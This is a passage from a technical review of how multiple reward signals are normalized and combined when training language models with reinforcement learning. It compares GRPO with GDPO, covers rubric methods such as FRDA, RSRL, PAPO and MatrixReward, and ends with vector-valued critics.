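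*GDPO* treats the format failure as a sign that dropping the division makes training unstable. The scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. Dropping the division doesn't change the balance between the rewards within a group, but it changes how much each group counts. When only the format varies in a group, GRPO's division turns the format scores into full-size advantages. Without the division, a format pass is worth 1 point in a batch where correctness can differ by 6. The untrained model rarely produced the format, and if the policy then stopped producing it altogether, the format reward no longer varied and provided no training signal.

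The same mismatch complicates the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. The standard deviation within a group can reach 3 for correctness but only 0.5 for format. At those values, if the two rewards are uncorrelated, format accounts for less than 3% of the variance in GRPO's advantages but 50% in GDPO's. Multiplying the format reward by 6 is the obvious thing to try before changing the algorithm, but the paper reports no such run.

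In the tool-calling runs by Olaleye and colleagues, GDPO clearly beat GRPO on held-out accuracy with three rewards, but not with two or four.

### Accuracy under a length limit

In the mathematics experiments, the NVIDIA team weighted correctness and the 4,000-token limit equally. They trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GRPO first and GDPO second.

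| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 23.1 / 29.4 | 50.2 / 53.1 | 54.6 / 56.9 |
| MATH | 83.6 / 86.2 | 94.1 / 93.9 | 93.9 / 93.9 |
| AMC | 64.5 / 69.0 | 83.8 / 84.0 | 85.2 / 84.3 |
| Minerva | 43.5 / 44.0 | 53.2 / 53.8 | 52.4 / 51.9 |
| Olympiad Bench | 44.3 / 46.6 | 60.2 / 59.7 | 66.8 / 67.5 |
| Average | 51.8 / 55.0 | 68.3 / 68.9 | 70.6 / 70.9 |

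GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, GRPO in four, and they tied in one. GDPO's average lead was 3.2 points for the smallest model and 0.6 and 0.3 for the other two. GDPO also had fewer responses over the length limit in all 15 comparisons. For Qwen3-4B on AIME, 0.1% of responses were over the limit with GDPO, compared with 2.5% with GRPO.

Part of GDPO's lead on the smallest model may depend on when training stopped. GRPO's correctness reward started to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. If the scores come from the final checkpoint, the gap might have been smaller at an earlier one. A late decline is still a disadvantage, but without repeated runs we can't tell how often it happens.

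The AIME leads of 2.9 and 2.3 points on the two larger models could be noise. The test has 30 questions and the team sampled 16 answers to each, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 2.3 points.

The improvement on length is what GDPO's coefficients predict, since the coefficient on length grows as long responses become rare.

The accuracy gains need another explanation. Ties between total rewards within a group can't explain them in the runs with a conditional length reward, because each kind of answer gets a different total. A wrong answer earns neither reward and totals 0, a long correct answer earns only the correctness reward and totals 1, and a short correct answer earns both and totals 2. Yet in these runs, with equal weights, DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 70.4% on the five benchmarks under GDPO and 68.3% under GRPO, a larger lead than with the ordinary length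 reward.

The relative scale of advantages in different groups might affect accuracy. Suppose half the answers in one group are correct, and only those answers are short enough. The correctness and length rewards agree, and GDPO's sums have a standard deviation of 2. In another group, every answer is correct and one is too long, so only the length reward varies and the standard deviation is 1. GRPO gives both groups a standard deviation of 1. GDPO therefore puts relatively more weight on prompts where the model still gets some answers wrong, which could well improve accuracy.

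The coding experiments have the same property. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps with a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward given only when the code passed all of them. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The table shows results averaged over four benchmarks, again with GRPO first.

| Rewards | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
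|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60.9% / 63.4% | 12.3% / 12.1% | 21.0% / 19.6% |
| Three | 61.9% / 62.0% | 15.5% / 12.1% | 14.2% / 12.8% |

Different reward vectors always have different totals here as well, because the length reward adds a point only to programs that pass every test, which a program that crashes can't do. So GDPO's leads must come from the weighting of the rewards or the scale of the groups.

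With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks. With three, that lead almost disappeared, and GDPO's gains were mainly in length and errors instead. This fits poorly with the argument from counting distinct advantages, which implies that decoupling should matter more as the number of rewards grows.

### Seven rewards for code

In an independent test with more rewards, Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 programming problems. The rewards were weighted 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for similarity to a reference program, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

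| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GRPO and GDPO were practically tied except on the 7B model, where GDPO led, and the table has no error bars. One of the four benchmarks is a set of 228 held-out problems from the same source as the training data. GDPO solved one more of these problems than GRPO at three of the model sizes and three fewer at the 3B size.

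The near-tie may also depend on whether the weights were applied before or after normalization. The formulas of Hu and colleagues include each weight in its reward. If their GDPO runs normalized those weighted rewards, normalization canceled the weights, and valid syntax counted as much as passing every test. The runs would then be weak evidence about GDPO with properly applied weights.

### A large gain in image captioning

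The largest reported gain comes from image captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model with eight captions per image. Judge models scored the share of a caption's claims that were correct, the share of a reference caption's content that it covered, and the quality of its language. These criteria are closer to a rubric than those in the other experiments.

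An ablation with equal weights summed the rewards instead of normalizing them separately. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption supports answers to questions about the image, and CapArena measures preference in pairwise comparisons.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
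| Summed reward | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Separate normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Training with the summed reward made the model worse on all three benchmarks. The 60-point gap on CapArena is much larger than the apparent noise. Two of the paper's tables give different scores, −12.0 and −19.0, for what seems to be the same setting with separate normalization.

The summed reward seems to have failed by making captions too short. A short caption makes fewer mistakes but covers less of the image. To discourage this, Ye and colleagues set the language reward to zero if a caption was less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. When they removed the lower limit but kept separate normalization, captions shrank to an average length of 80 and DCScore fell to 39.4, close to the summed reward's 38.0.

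With different weights, the summed reward might therefore have avoided this problem. For their main results with separate normalization, Ye and colleagues lowered the weight on correct claims to 0.1 and gave the other two rewards 0.3 each. The CapArena score improved to −3.8, while DCScore fell to 50.8. The summed reward in the ablation had equal weights, so it did not benefit from this tuning.

### Losses on molecules and Wikipedia search

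In *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), normalizing each reward separately (GDPO) did much worse than normalizing their sum (GRPO). The task was to modify a molecule so that some properties improved while others stayed within set limits. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training it on a plain average of the property scores, with four molecules per group, reduced this to 24.2% under GRPO and 9.5% under GDPO.

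Separate normalization didn't help here, even though molecular properties have very different scales. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which lets a model improve on easy properties while getting worse on harder ones. Normalizing each property first doesn't prevent this. The estimated spreads are also noisy because each group has only four molecules.

Both methods improved once the team rescaled the scores and stopped averaging them. GRPO then used the geometric mean of the scores, which is low if any one of them is low. GDPO used a smooth minimum of the standardized scores:

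$$A_i = -\log \sum_k e^{-z_{k,i}}$$

The success rates below cover property combinations close to those in training and new ones, with GRPO first.

| Model | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.9% / 47.0% | 39.5% / 38.3% |
| Llama | 40.3% / 43.4% | 37.2% / 35.6% |

GRPO was ahead in three of the four cases, but the two methods combined the properties with different formulas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. The smooth minimum also makes the average advantage in a group negative, at most $-\log K$ for $K$ properties, or −1.39 for four. Unless the code then subtracts the mean, the update lowers the probability of many of the better molecules too.

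The other negative report concerns a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four attempts to normalize the agent's rewards separately. Verma calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO) and presents it as distinct from NVIDIA's GDPO, although both standardize each reward within the group and then combine them.

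| Run | Variant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separately normalized rewards | Failed |
| G2 | Separate rewards for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | Strategy rewards with a gate | Ran out of memory near step 213, without having learned |
| G4 | A budget for the value of each extra action | No learning by about step 250 |

Only G3 clearly stopped for an engineering reason, and it hadn't been improving before that. It's unclear from the log whether G2's problem was the software or the learning. G1 and G4 look like failures to learn, but the log has no benchmark scores for them.

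Verma argues that the separate gradients canceled because the rewards were correlated, but standardized scores reinforce each other when rewards are positively correlated. Cancellation requires rewards that conflict, as accuracy and a penalty on search costs might. Verma also blames dilution, which is a simpler explanation. With five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, accuracy supplies only a fifth of the variance, whereas the gate in the summed baseline let it dominate. Giving accuracy a larger weight after normalization might have fixed the problem.

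The baseline also had a separate method for keeping the agent's outputs varied. Its results show that a small test can be misleading. The baseline's best score on TriviaQA, a question-answering benchmark, was 66.7% on about 36 questions, but a later evaluation on 500 questions gave 44.0%.

Some reports of success with GDPO don't compare it with a summed reward on the same task. In *APE*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to rewrite prompts for image generators. Thirty steps of GDPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 0.823 to 0.836. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so GRPO might have done just as well.

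### A summed reward with better weights

None of the comparisons above gives the summed reward weights that correct for differences in spread. The experiment would be simple. A short pilot run would measure the average spread $\bar\sigma_k$ of each reward within a group. GRPO would then train on

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\bar\sigma_k}\, r_{k,i}$$

with the weights fixed. If this matched GDPO, the gain from GDPO would come from better average weights. If GDPO still did better, then adapting the weights to each prompt, or to each stage of training, would have some value of its own. The summed reward should also get GDPO's batch-wide rescaling, because otherwise the two methods differ in more than their weights.

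Two existing experiments come close to a direct comparison. In one, a translation test, Ichihara and colleagues found that normalizing each reward with fixed statistics worked almost as well as normalizing it within each group.

*GDPO* also varied the weight on the length reward. With the conditional length reward, halving GRPO's length weight raised its average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks from 68.3% to 70.4%, matching GDPO at equal weights. However, 17.1% of GRPO's responses then exceeded the length limit, compared with 4.9% for GDPO at equal weights.

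This sweep is only a partial control because it never raised the length weight above 1. With the ordinary length reward, correcting for the difference in spread would eventually require a higher weight. If half the answers in a large group are correct and 2% are too long, the standard deviations of the correctness and length rewards are 0.50 and 0.14, so the length weight would have to be about 3.6 times the correctness weight. GRPO might match GDPO's low violation rates with such a weight, but nobody has reported that run.

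Weighting by spread would probably make little difference for the conditional reward, because once most correct answers are short, nearly the same responses earn both rewards and the two spreads are similar. A better control for this case would be GRPO without dividing by each group's standard deviation but with GDPO's batch-wide rescaling, since it would preserve some differences in scale without normalizing the rewards separately.

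Even if fixed weights explained all of GDPO's gains, GDPO would still be convenient, because it needs no pilot run and adjusts as the spreads change. This matters more for rubrics. The medical and science rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain roughly 300,000 criteria, most of them written for a single prompt. A pilot run would have to estimate the spread of each of these from responses to that prompt alone, and the estimates would go out of date as the model learned. The comparisons above all use a short list of rewards shared across prompts, so they don't test either method on prompt-specific criteria.

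## Choosing what to normalize in a long rubric

The head-to-head experiments used between two and seven rewards, and every prompt in a dataset shared the same list. Rubrics, however, have new criteria for each prompt, usually written by a language model, and the list can be long. The writing prompts that Fan and colleagues used had 31 or 32 criteria each. Most criteria are pass/fail, and the training algorithm often compares only eight responses at a time. Many criteria in a long rubric therefore give every response in a group the same score, which leaves no differences to normalize.

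### Criteria that do not vary

If the model passes a criterion with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group get the same score on it with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With a 90% pass rate and a group of eight, this is about $0.9^8$, or 43%, because the chance that all eight fail is negligible.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
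| 90% (or 10%) | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 98% (or 2%) | 85% | 72% | 52% |

Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, and the model passes 20 of them 90% of the time and the other ten half the time. The 20 easy criteria carry 67% of the stated weight. A criterion is active in a group if some responses pass it and others fail. In an average group of eight responses, about 11 of the easy criteria and nearly all of the harder ten are active, so the easy criteria carry about 53% of the active weight. Which criteria are active also changes by chance from one group to the next, even for the same prompt.

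The number of active criteria also affects the size of the update. Under GDPO, advantages are typically 4.6 times as large in a group with 21 uncorrelated active criteria of equal weight as in a group with one. A method that normalizes the total again within each group removes this difference, so a group in which only one of 30 criteria varies still gets full-size advantages.

Most inactive criteria seem to be inactive because every response satisfies them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all responses in a group have the same reward, it is almost always because every response satisfies every criterion. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, tracks the share of its initial criteria that have given all eight responses full credit at least once. This share rises faster later in training, but it overstates how many criteria the model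 has mastered. A criterion with a 70% pass rate has a 45% chance of giving all eight responses full credit at least once in ten groups.

*RuACT* (2026) treats the two kinds of inactive criteria differently. If all eight responses fail a criterion, it guides the model toward the missing behavior. If all eight pass, it replaces the pass/fail check with finer "child" criteria and keeps the original weight. When scored on a finer scale, responses differed in quality on 71% of the initially saturated criteria. No normalization could have recovered these differences from the pass/fail scores.

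Losing many criteria for one update isn't necessarily harmful. *Rubric Dropout* deliberately removes criteria at random, and worked best when it removed about half of them. But random removal affects every criterion equally often, whereas inactivity mostly affects criteria that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

### Splitting a criterion in two

Long rubrics also raise the question of what counts as one criterion. Suppose a version of the bicarbonate rubric has two criteria of weight 1, giving the safe dose and using the patient's data. For the second, the judge gives half a point for using the patient's body weight and half for using the blood values. The model writes eight responses, one for each combination of safe dose or not, body weight used or not, and blood values used or not.

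Suppose the author splits the second criterion into two pass/fail criteria, one for the weight and one for the blood values. The responses and the judge's findings stay the same. The table shows what share of the variance in the combined score comes from patient data.

| Method | One criterion | Two, weight 1 each | Two, weight ½ each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Normalizing each criterion | 50% | 67% | 33% |
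| Normalizing each dimension | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If an author splits a criterion in two, a summed reward preserves its share as long as the author also splits the weight. Normalizing each criterion changes the share whether or not the weight is split. After normalization, the unsplit criterion has a variance of 1. Its two halves are uncorrelated here, so their combined variance is 2 if each keeps the full weight and 0.5 if each gets half.

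The last row treats patient data as one dimension, meaning a set of related criteria with a single score. That score is the share of the dimension's weight that a response earns, which is the same before and after the split. (If the judge had originally required both facts for a pass, the split would also introduce partial credit, and the dimension's scores would change.)

### Normalizing whole dimensions

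Xia and colleagues use dimensions in this way in their method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA). For chat, the dimensions are instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. A language model assigns each criterion to one of them, and a typical rubric covers between two and five. If $S$ is the set of dimensions that a rubric covers, FRDA computes

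$$r_{d,i} = \frac{\sum_{k \in d} w_k\, r_{k,i}}{\sum_{k \in d} w_k}, \qquad D_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{d \in S}\frac{r_{d,i}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}, \qquad A_i = \frac{D_i}{\operatorname{std}(D)}$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of a dimension's scores within the group. (The formula leaves out small constants.) Stated weights still matter within a dimension, but each dimension that varies has the same variance, however many criteria it contains.

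The last step normalizes within the group instead of across the batch, so FRDA loses differences in scale between groups, just as GRPO does. When dimensions conflict, this step also magnifies the small signal left after they partly cancel. If two dimensions have a correlation of −0.98, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and dividing by that standard deviation makes the signal ten times larger.

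Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on chat, science and medical rubrics, with eight responses per prompt. Each score below is the mean over checkpoints from steps 400 to 600, when reward hacking usually appears. The dropout column shows scores for the better of two dropout rates.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Summed reward | Dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
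| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

FRDA's lead over dropout nearly disappeared in medicine, where the rubrics spread their weight most evenly across dimensions. That fits the paper's explanation that FRDA helps by stopping dimensions with many criteria from dominating. In chat, the summed reward encouraged long answers, and by step 600 FRDA's answers were 13% shorter.

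An ablation gave the dimensions equal weights without normalizing them separately. It averaged the raw dimension scores and applied GRPO to the result, and it scored 64.8 on Arena-Hard, below even the ordinary sum. The reason is easiest to see with two dimensions, one with six criteria and one with a single criterion. If half the responses pass each criterion, and the criteria are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the dimensions contribute these shares of the variance:

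| Method | Six-criterion dimension | Single-criterion dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward, or normalizing each criterion | 86% | 14% |
| Averaging raw dimension scores | 14% | 86% |
| FRDA | 50% | 50% |

Averaging the raw scores reverses the original imbalance, because an average of six uncorrelated verdicts varies much less than a single verdict.

This ablation is one of the cleanest tests of separate normalization on real rubrics. Both methods give each dimension the same weight and normalize the total within the group, so they differ only in the division by $\sigma_d$. Scale between groups, which complicates most comparisons of GDPO with GRPO, can't explain the 7.7-point gap, but better fixed weights might close it. In the two-dimension example, multiplying each raw dimension score by the square root of its number of criteria would equalize the variances without dividing by $\sigma_d$.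 Xia and colleagues didn't test such a rule or normalization of each criterion, so their results don't show that a dimension is a better unit to normalize than a criterion.

FRDA also overrides some of the rubric author's choices. An author may write six criteria on facts and one on style because facts matter more, and FRDA discards that information. If a dimension contains only an optional criterion with a weight of 0.3, that criterion counts as much as a whole dimension of essential ones. The result also depends on the list of dimensions. Dividing communication style into tone and conciseness would double its weight, so the splitting problem recurs at the level of dimensions.

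### When most of a dimension is already mastered

Inactive criteria make it important whether a method normalizes before or after it groups them. Huang and colleagues group criteria into "capability channels", such as causal explanation or assessment of evidence, for their method RSRL (Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning). Unlike FRDA, they standardize each eligible criterion first and then average within the channel:

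$$C_{c,i} = \sum_{k \in c} p_k\, z_{k,i}, \qquad B_i = \frac{1}{K_c}\sum_c C_{c,i}$$

Here $p_k$ is a fixed share, the shares in a channel add up to 1, and $K_c$ is the number of channels.

Suppose a dimension has five equal criteria, every response passes four of them, and half the responses pass the fifth. FRDA's dimension score is either 0.8 or 1.0, which normalizes to −1 or +1, so the fifth criterion gets the dimension's full weight. In RSRL its weight stays at one fifth, and the channel score is −0.2 or +0.2. FRDA therefore keeps the dimension's influence on training at full strength until the model masters the last criterion, while RSRL reduces a channel's influence as its criteria saturate. Reducing it seems safer when the last varying criterion is unreliable, since a small spread can be mostly judge noise.

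RSRL then gives extra credit to the weakest channel. It estimates each channel's performance from four separate responses to the same prompt, combined with past results on other prompts, and picks the channel furthest below a target of 0.75. If $T_i$ is that channel's score, the new total is

$$H_i = B_i + \lambda\, s\, \frac{R'_i}{\lVert R' \rVert}$$

where $R'$ is the residual $T-B$ after removing half of the part that simply repeats $B$, $s$ sets the scale, and $\lambda$ grows with the channel's deficit, up to 0.45. RSRL uses $H$ only if the change favors the weak channel and preserves every ordering on which $T$ and $B$ agree. Otherwise it falls back on $B$.

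When two uncorrelated channels have equal variance, each supplies half the variance of $B$. If the weaker channel has a performance of 0.42 and a fully reliable estimate, the residual raises that channel's share to 66%. At a performance of zero, its share reaches 95%. The extra credit can therefore change the balance between channels far more than choosing between a sum and separate normalization usually does.

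RSRL also steers half of the responses toward the weak capability when the model rarely shows it. It scored 2.6, 1.8, 2.4 and 0.1 points higher on four science benchmarks than a baseline that normalizes each criterion and averages the active ones.

The ablations don't show that channels help on their own. On 128 development questions, the full RSRL method scored 55.4 and the per-criterion baseline scored 54.3. Without the residual, RSRL used channel averages and guided responses and scored 48.5. Without the guided responses, it scored 48.4. Both partial versions did much worse than the baseline, which would be surprising if each component were useful by itself. The training rubrics also had at most 25 criteria, fewer than some rubrics in use.

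### Thresholds and correct answers

Dividing by a standard deviation removes the absolute level of a score, so a group in which every response fails can look like one in which half succeed. Yu and colleagues try to preserve the level by stretching each criterion's scores between fixed endpoints:

$$\tilde r_{k,i} = \ell_k + (u_k-\ell_k)\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\min_j r_{k,j}}{\max_j r_{k,j}-\min_j r_{k,j}}$$

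As described earlier, the endpoints $\ell_k$ and $u_k$ are normally 0 and 1, but $u_k$ is 0.5 if every response scores below a threshold, and $\ell_k$ is 0.5 if every response scores above it. If all responses have the same score, they all receive $u_k$ when that score is above the threshold and $\ell_k$ otherwise.

The paper calls this decoupled normalization, and it leaves pass/fail scores unchanged. If a group has both passes and fails, its scores already run from 0 to 1. If all pass, the scores stay at 1, and if all fail, they stay at 0. For a mostly pass/fail rubric, the method is therefore close to an ordinary weighted sum. It makes a difference for continuous scores, such as how closely a transcription matches the correct text.

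A gate then sets the total to zero if any essential criterion is below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. Suppose eight transcriptions all fail the single essential criterion, with different scores from 0.10 to 0.30 and a threshold of 0.5. Stretching these scores to the full range would give the best transcription full credit. The upper endpoint for this group is 0.5, so the best transcription gets 0.5 instead. That counts as partly satisfied, so it passes the gate, while the other seven get zero. GRPO then gives it an advantage of 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight, so capping the credit at 0.5 does not limit the size of the update.

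The full method raised the average score on 15 visual benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points across three training sets, respectively, compared with rewarding only the final answer. These gains could come from the extra criteria, the gate or the stretching.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, change which responses enter the normalization. Their method is for mathematics problems with checkable answers. A judge uses a rubric to give the reasoning a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The outcome reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, gets the usual normalization over the whole group. The reasoning score gets its own normalization over the correct responses only:

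$$A_i = \frac{r^{\text{out}}_i-\mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} + \begin{cases}\dfrac{r^{\text{proc}}_i-\mu_C}{\sigma_C} & \text{if response } i \text{ is correct}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation among the correct responses. If fewer than two responses are correct, the second term is zero for all of them.

The table compares this with two alternatives for a group of eight responses, of which four are wrong, two are correct with sound reasoning and two are correct with minor flaws. One alternative multiplies the two rewards and applies GRPO. The other normalizes the reasoning score over all eight responses, with zeros for the wrong ones, and adds it to the outcome advantage. The last row gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

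| | Multiplied | Normalized over all | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sound | +1.51 | +2.51 | +2.00 |
| Correct, minor flaws | +0.30 | +1.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1.90 | −1.00 |
| OlympiadBench accuracy | 46.7% | 49.6% | 51.3% |

Training on the outcome alone reached 46.3%. Tan and colleagues say multiplication did poorly because it suppresses differences in reasoning in mixed groups and gives near-zero advantages in groups where every answer is correct. The formulas don't support this explanation. When every answer is correct, all three methods give the same advantages. In mixed groups, the advantage in the second column is the one in the first plus the outcome advantage. The second method therefore puts more relative weight on correctness, yet it scored almost three points higher. Larger updates in mixed groups might explain that gain. PAPO's further 1.7 points could come from its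 stronger emphasis on reasoning among correct answers.

Giving correct responses more distinct advantages improves the signal only if the scores used to break ties carry information. In a control experiment, random scores replaced the judge's scores, with the same normalization over correct responses, and the model did worse than with the outcome reward alone.

In larger groups, PAPO can give a correct answer a lower advantage than a wrong one. If eight of 16 answers are correct and only one of those eight has flawed reasoning, that answer's advantage is $1-2.65=-1.65$, compared with −1 for a wrong answer. This can't happen in groups of eight, the size Tan and colleagues used.

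### Ranking by distance instead of adding

All these methods add scores at some point. *MatrixReward* replaces the addition with distances. Shen and colleagues have a judge compare every pair of responses on every criterion, which gives response $i$ a win rate $M_{k,i}$ on criterion $k$. They divide each criterion's win rates by $\sqrt{\sum_j M_{k,j}^2}$ and multiply by a weight that combines the author's stated importance with spread and correlation. The highest value on each criterion forms the positive ideal, and the lowest forms the negative ideal. A response's reward is

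$$\frac{D_i^-}{D_i^- + D_i^+}$$

where $D_i^-$ and $D_i^+$ are its straight-line distances to the negative and positive ideals. GRPO then normalizes these rewards within the group.

Unlike a sum, this rule can separate responses with equal totals. With three equally weighted criteria, rescaled so that the ideals are at 0 and 1, the profiles (1, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) have the same total, but the uneven one scores 0.56 and the balanced one 0.60. The preference reverses below the midpoint, where (1, 0.2, 0) scores 0.44 and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) scores 0.40. The rule therefore favors balance among good responses and a single strength among poor ones.

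This difference disappears when each criterion has only two possible values. The squared distances to the two ideals then add up to a constant, so the reward ranks responses by a weighted sum whose coefficients are the squared gaps between the ideals. If the gaps are proportional to the weights, passing one criterion of weight 2 outranks passing three criteria of weight 1, because 2² is greater than 1² + 1² + 1². The method is non-additive only with graded scores, such as pairwise win rates.

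On four chat and writing benchmarks, *MatrixReward* averaged 63.0, while a weighted average of the win rates scored 59.8. Most of *MatrixReward*'s lead over GDPO, which scored 55.6, comes from pairwise judging, since it averaged only 57.9 when the judge scored each response separately. GRPO scored 54.8, but its judge gave one overall score per response, so the gap between GDPO and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of summing. With four criteria and eight responses, pairwise judging takes 112 judge calls per group, compared with eight for scoring each response once.

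### The case for a single total

Bhattarai and colleagues use the rubric's structure to score responses, then train with ordinary GRPO on the total. Unlike a pass/fail verdict, which allows only two rewards, the total can reflect many degrees of partial success. Early in training, when almost every response is flawed, this lets the algorithm distinguish a poor response from a half-finished one. The paper doesn't discuss normalizing each criterion separately, but if the detailed scoring supplies most of the benefit, a single total may be enough.

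The number of possible totals supports this. The seven criteria of the original bicarbonate rubric can pass or fail in 128 combinations, which give 34 different totals under the weights 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Ties also become less of a problem as rubrics grow. With 30 equally weighted, independent criteria that each pass 50% of the time, two responses have the same total only about 10% of the time, and a group of eight identical totals is practically impossible.

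Bhattarai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scientific rubrics with five to ten criteria, using an ordinary total as the reward. Its score on held-out rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. They sampled 32 responses per prompt, which keeps more criteria active than a group of eight would. This single training run shows that a model can learn a great deal from totals, but it had no decoupled baseline, so we can't tell whether decoupling would have taught the model less.

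The chat experiment by Xia and colleagues is the strongest evidence on the other side. The total rubric score rose at nearly the same rate under FRDA and the summed reward, but the resulting models differed by five points on Arena-Hard. Models with similar totals therefore differed in quality depending on which criteria they had learned to pass. Bhattarai and colleagues could reply that the rubric's weights were wrong, and that an author who cared about conciseness should have given it more weight. That reply is reasonable for a short rubric, but choosing the right weights is hard for a language model writing dozens of criteria for each of thousands of prompts.

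*CoCA* (2026) points out that if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the advantage of the summed reward still splits exactly into each criterion's contribution. But standard training gives every token the whole sum, and normalizing dimensions or channels instead of criteria doesn't change that.

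## Separate value heads and vector-valued critics

GRPO and GDPO assign one advantage to the whole response, so they cannot reward the sentence that passed one criterion and penalize the sentence that failed another. A critic makes this possible because it predicts future reward at every step. A critic with several outputs predicts the future reward for each component separately.

### One head per reward component

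A critic estimates the value of a state, meaning the reward that the policy can expect from that point on. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before step $t$. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A single TD error depends heavily on the next prediction, which may be wrong. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) therefore adds the later TD errors with declining weights:

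$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the TD error. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate value predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$.

A vector-valued critic has one head $V_k$ for each reward component, and each head has its own TD error and its own advantage:

$$\delta_{k,t} = r_{k,t} + \gamma V_k(s_{t+1}) - V_k(s_t), \qquad A_{k,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{k,t+l}$$

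Suppose the model answers the bicarbonate question in two sentences. The first explains why doctors begin with a partial correction, and the second recommends giving the full 780 milliequivalents at once. Criterion A is for a safe dose and criterion B is for the explanation, and each has weight 1. The judge scores both at the end, and there is no discounting.

| | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
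| Prediction before the response | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Prediction after the explanation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Final score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Head A's prediction rises after the first sentence because a model that explains partial correction usually recommends a safe dose. With $\lambda = 0$, the explanation gets advantages of +0.30 and +0.50, which add up to +0.80. The dose gets −0.70 and 0, which add up to −0.70.

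A critic with a single head for the total would predict 0.90 and then 1.70, and would produce the same +0.80 and −0.70. The good and bad sentences get different advantages because there is a critic, however many heads it has. The extra heads show which criterion was responsible, but they don't change the update.

### Proof that the heads add up

This holds in general if the policy is fixed, the heads share one discount and one $\lambda$, and the values are exact. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the value of the summed reward is

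$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k w_k r_{k,t} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right] = \sum_k w_k V_k(s)$$

Putting this into the TD error gives

$$\delta_t = \sum_k w_k\left[r_{k,t} + \gamma V_k(s_{t+1}) - V_k(s_t)\right] = \sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,t}$$

GAE only multiplies TD errors by constants and adds them, so $A_t = \sum_k w_k A_{k,t}$. Keeping the rewards separate until after the critic therefore does not by itself change the advantage.

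Several things can break the equality:

- **Normalizing each head.** Dividing each head's advantages by their own standard deviation changes the relative weights, just as decoupled normalization does with a group's scores.
- **Different discounts.** A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at a discount of 0.99 and 90% at 0.999. In general, no critic with a single discount can match the sum of two such heads.
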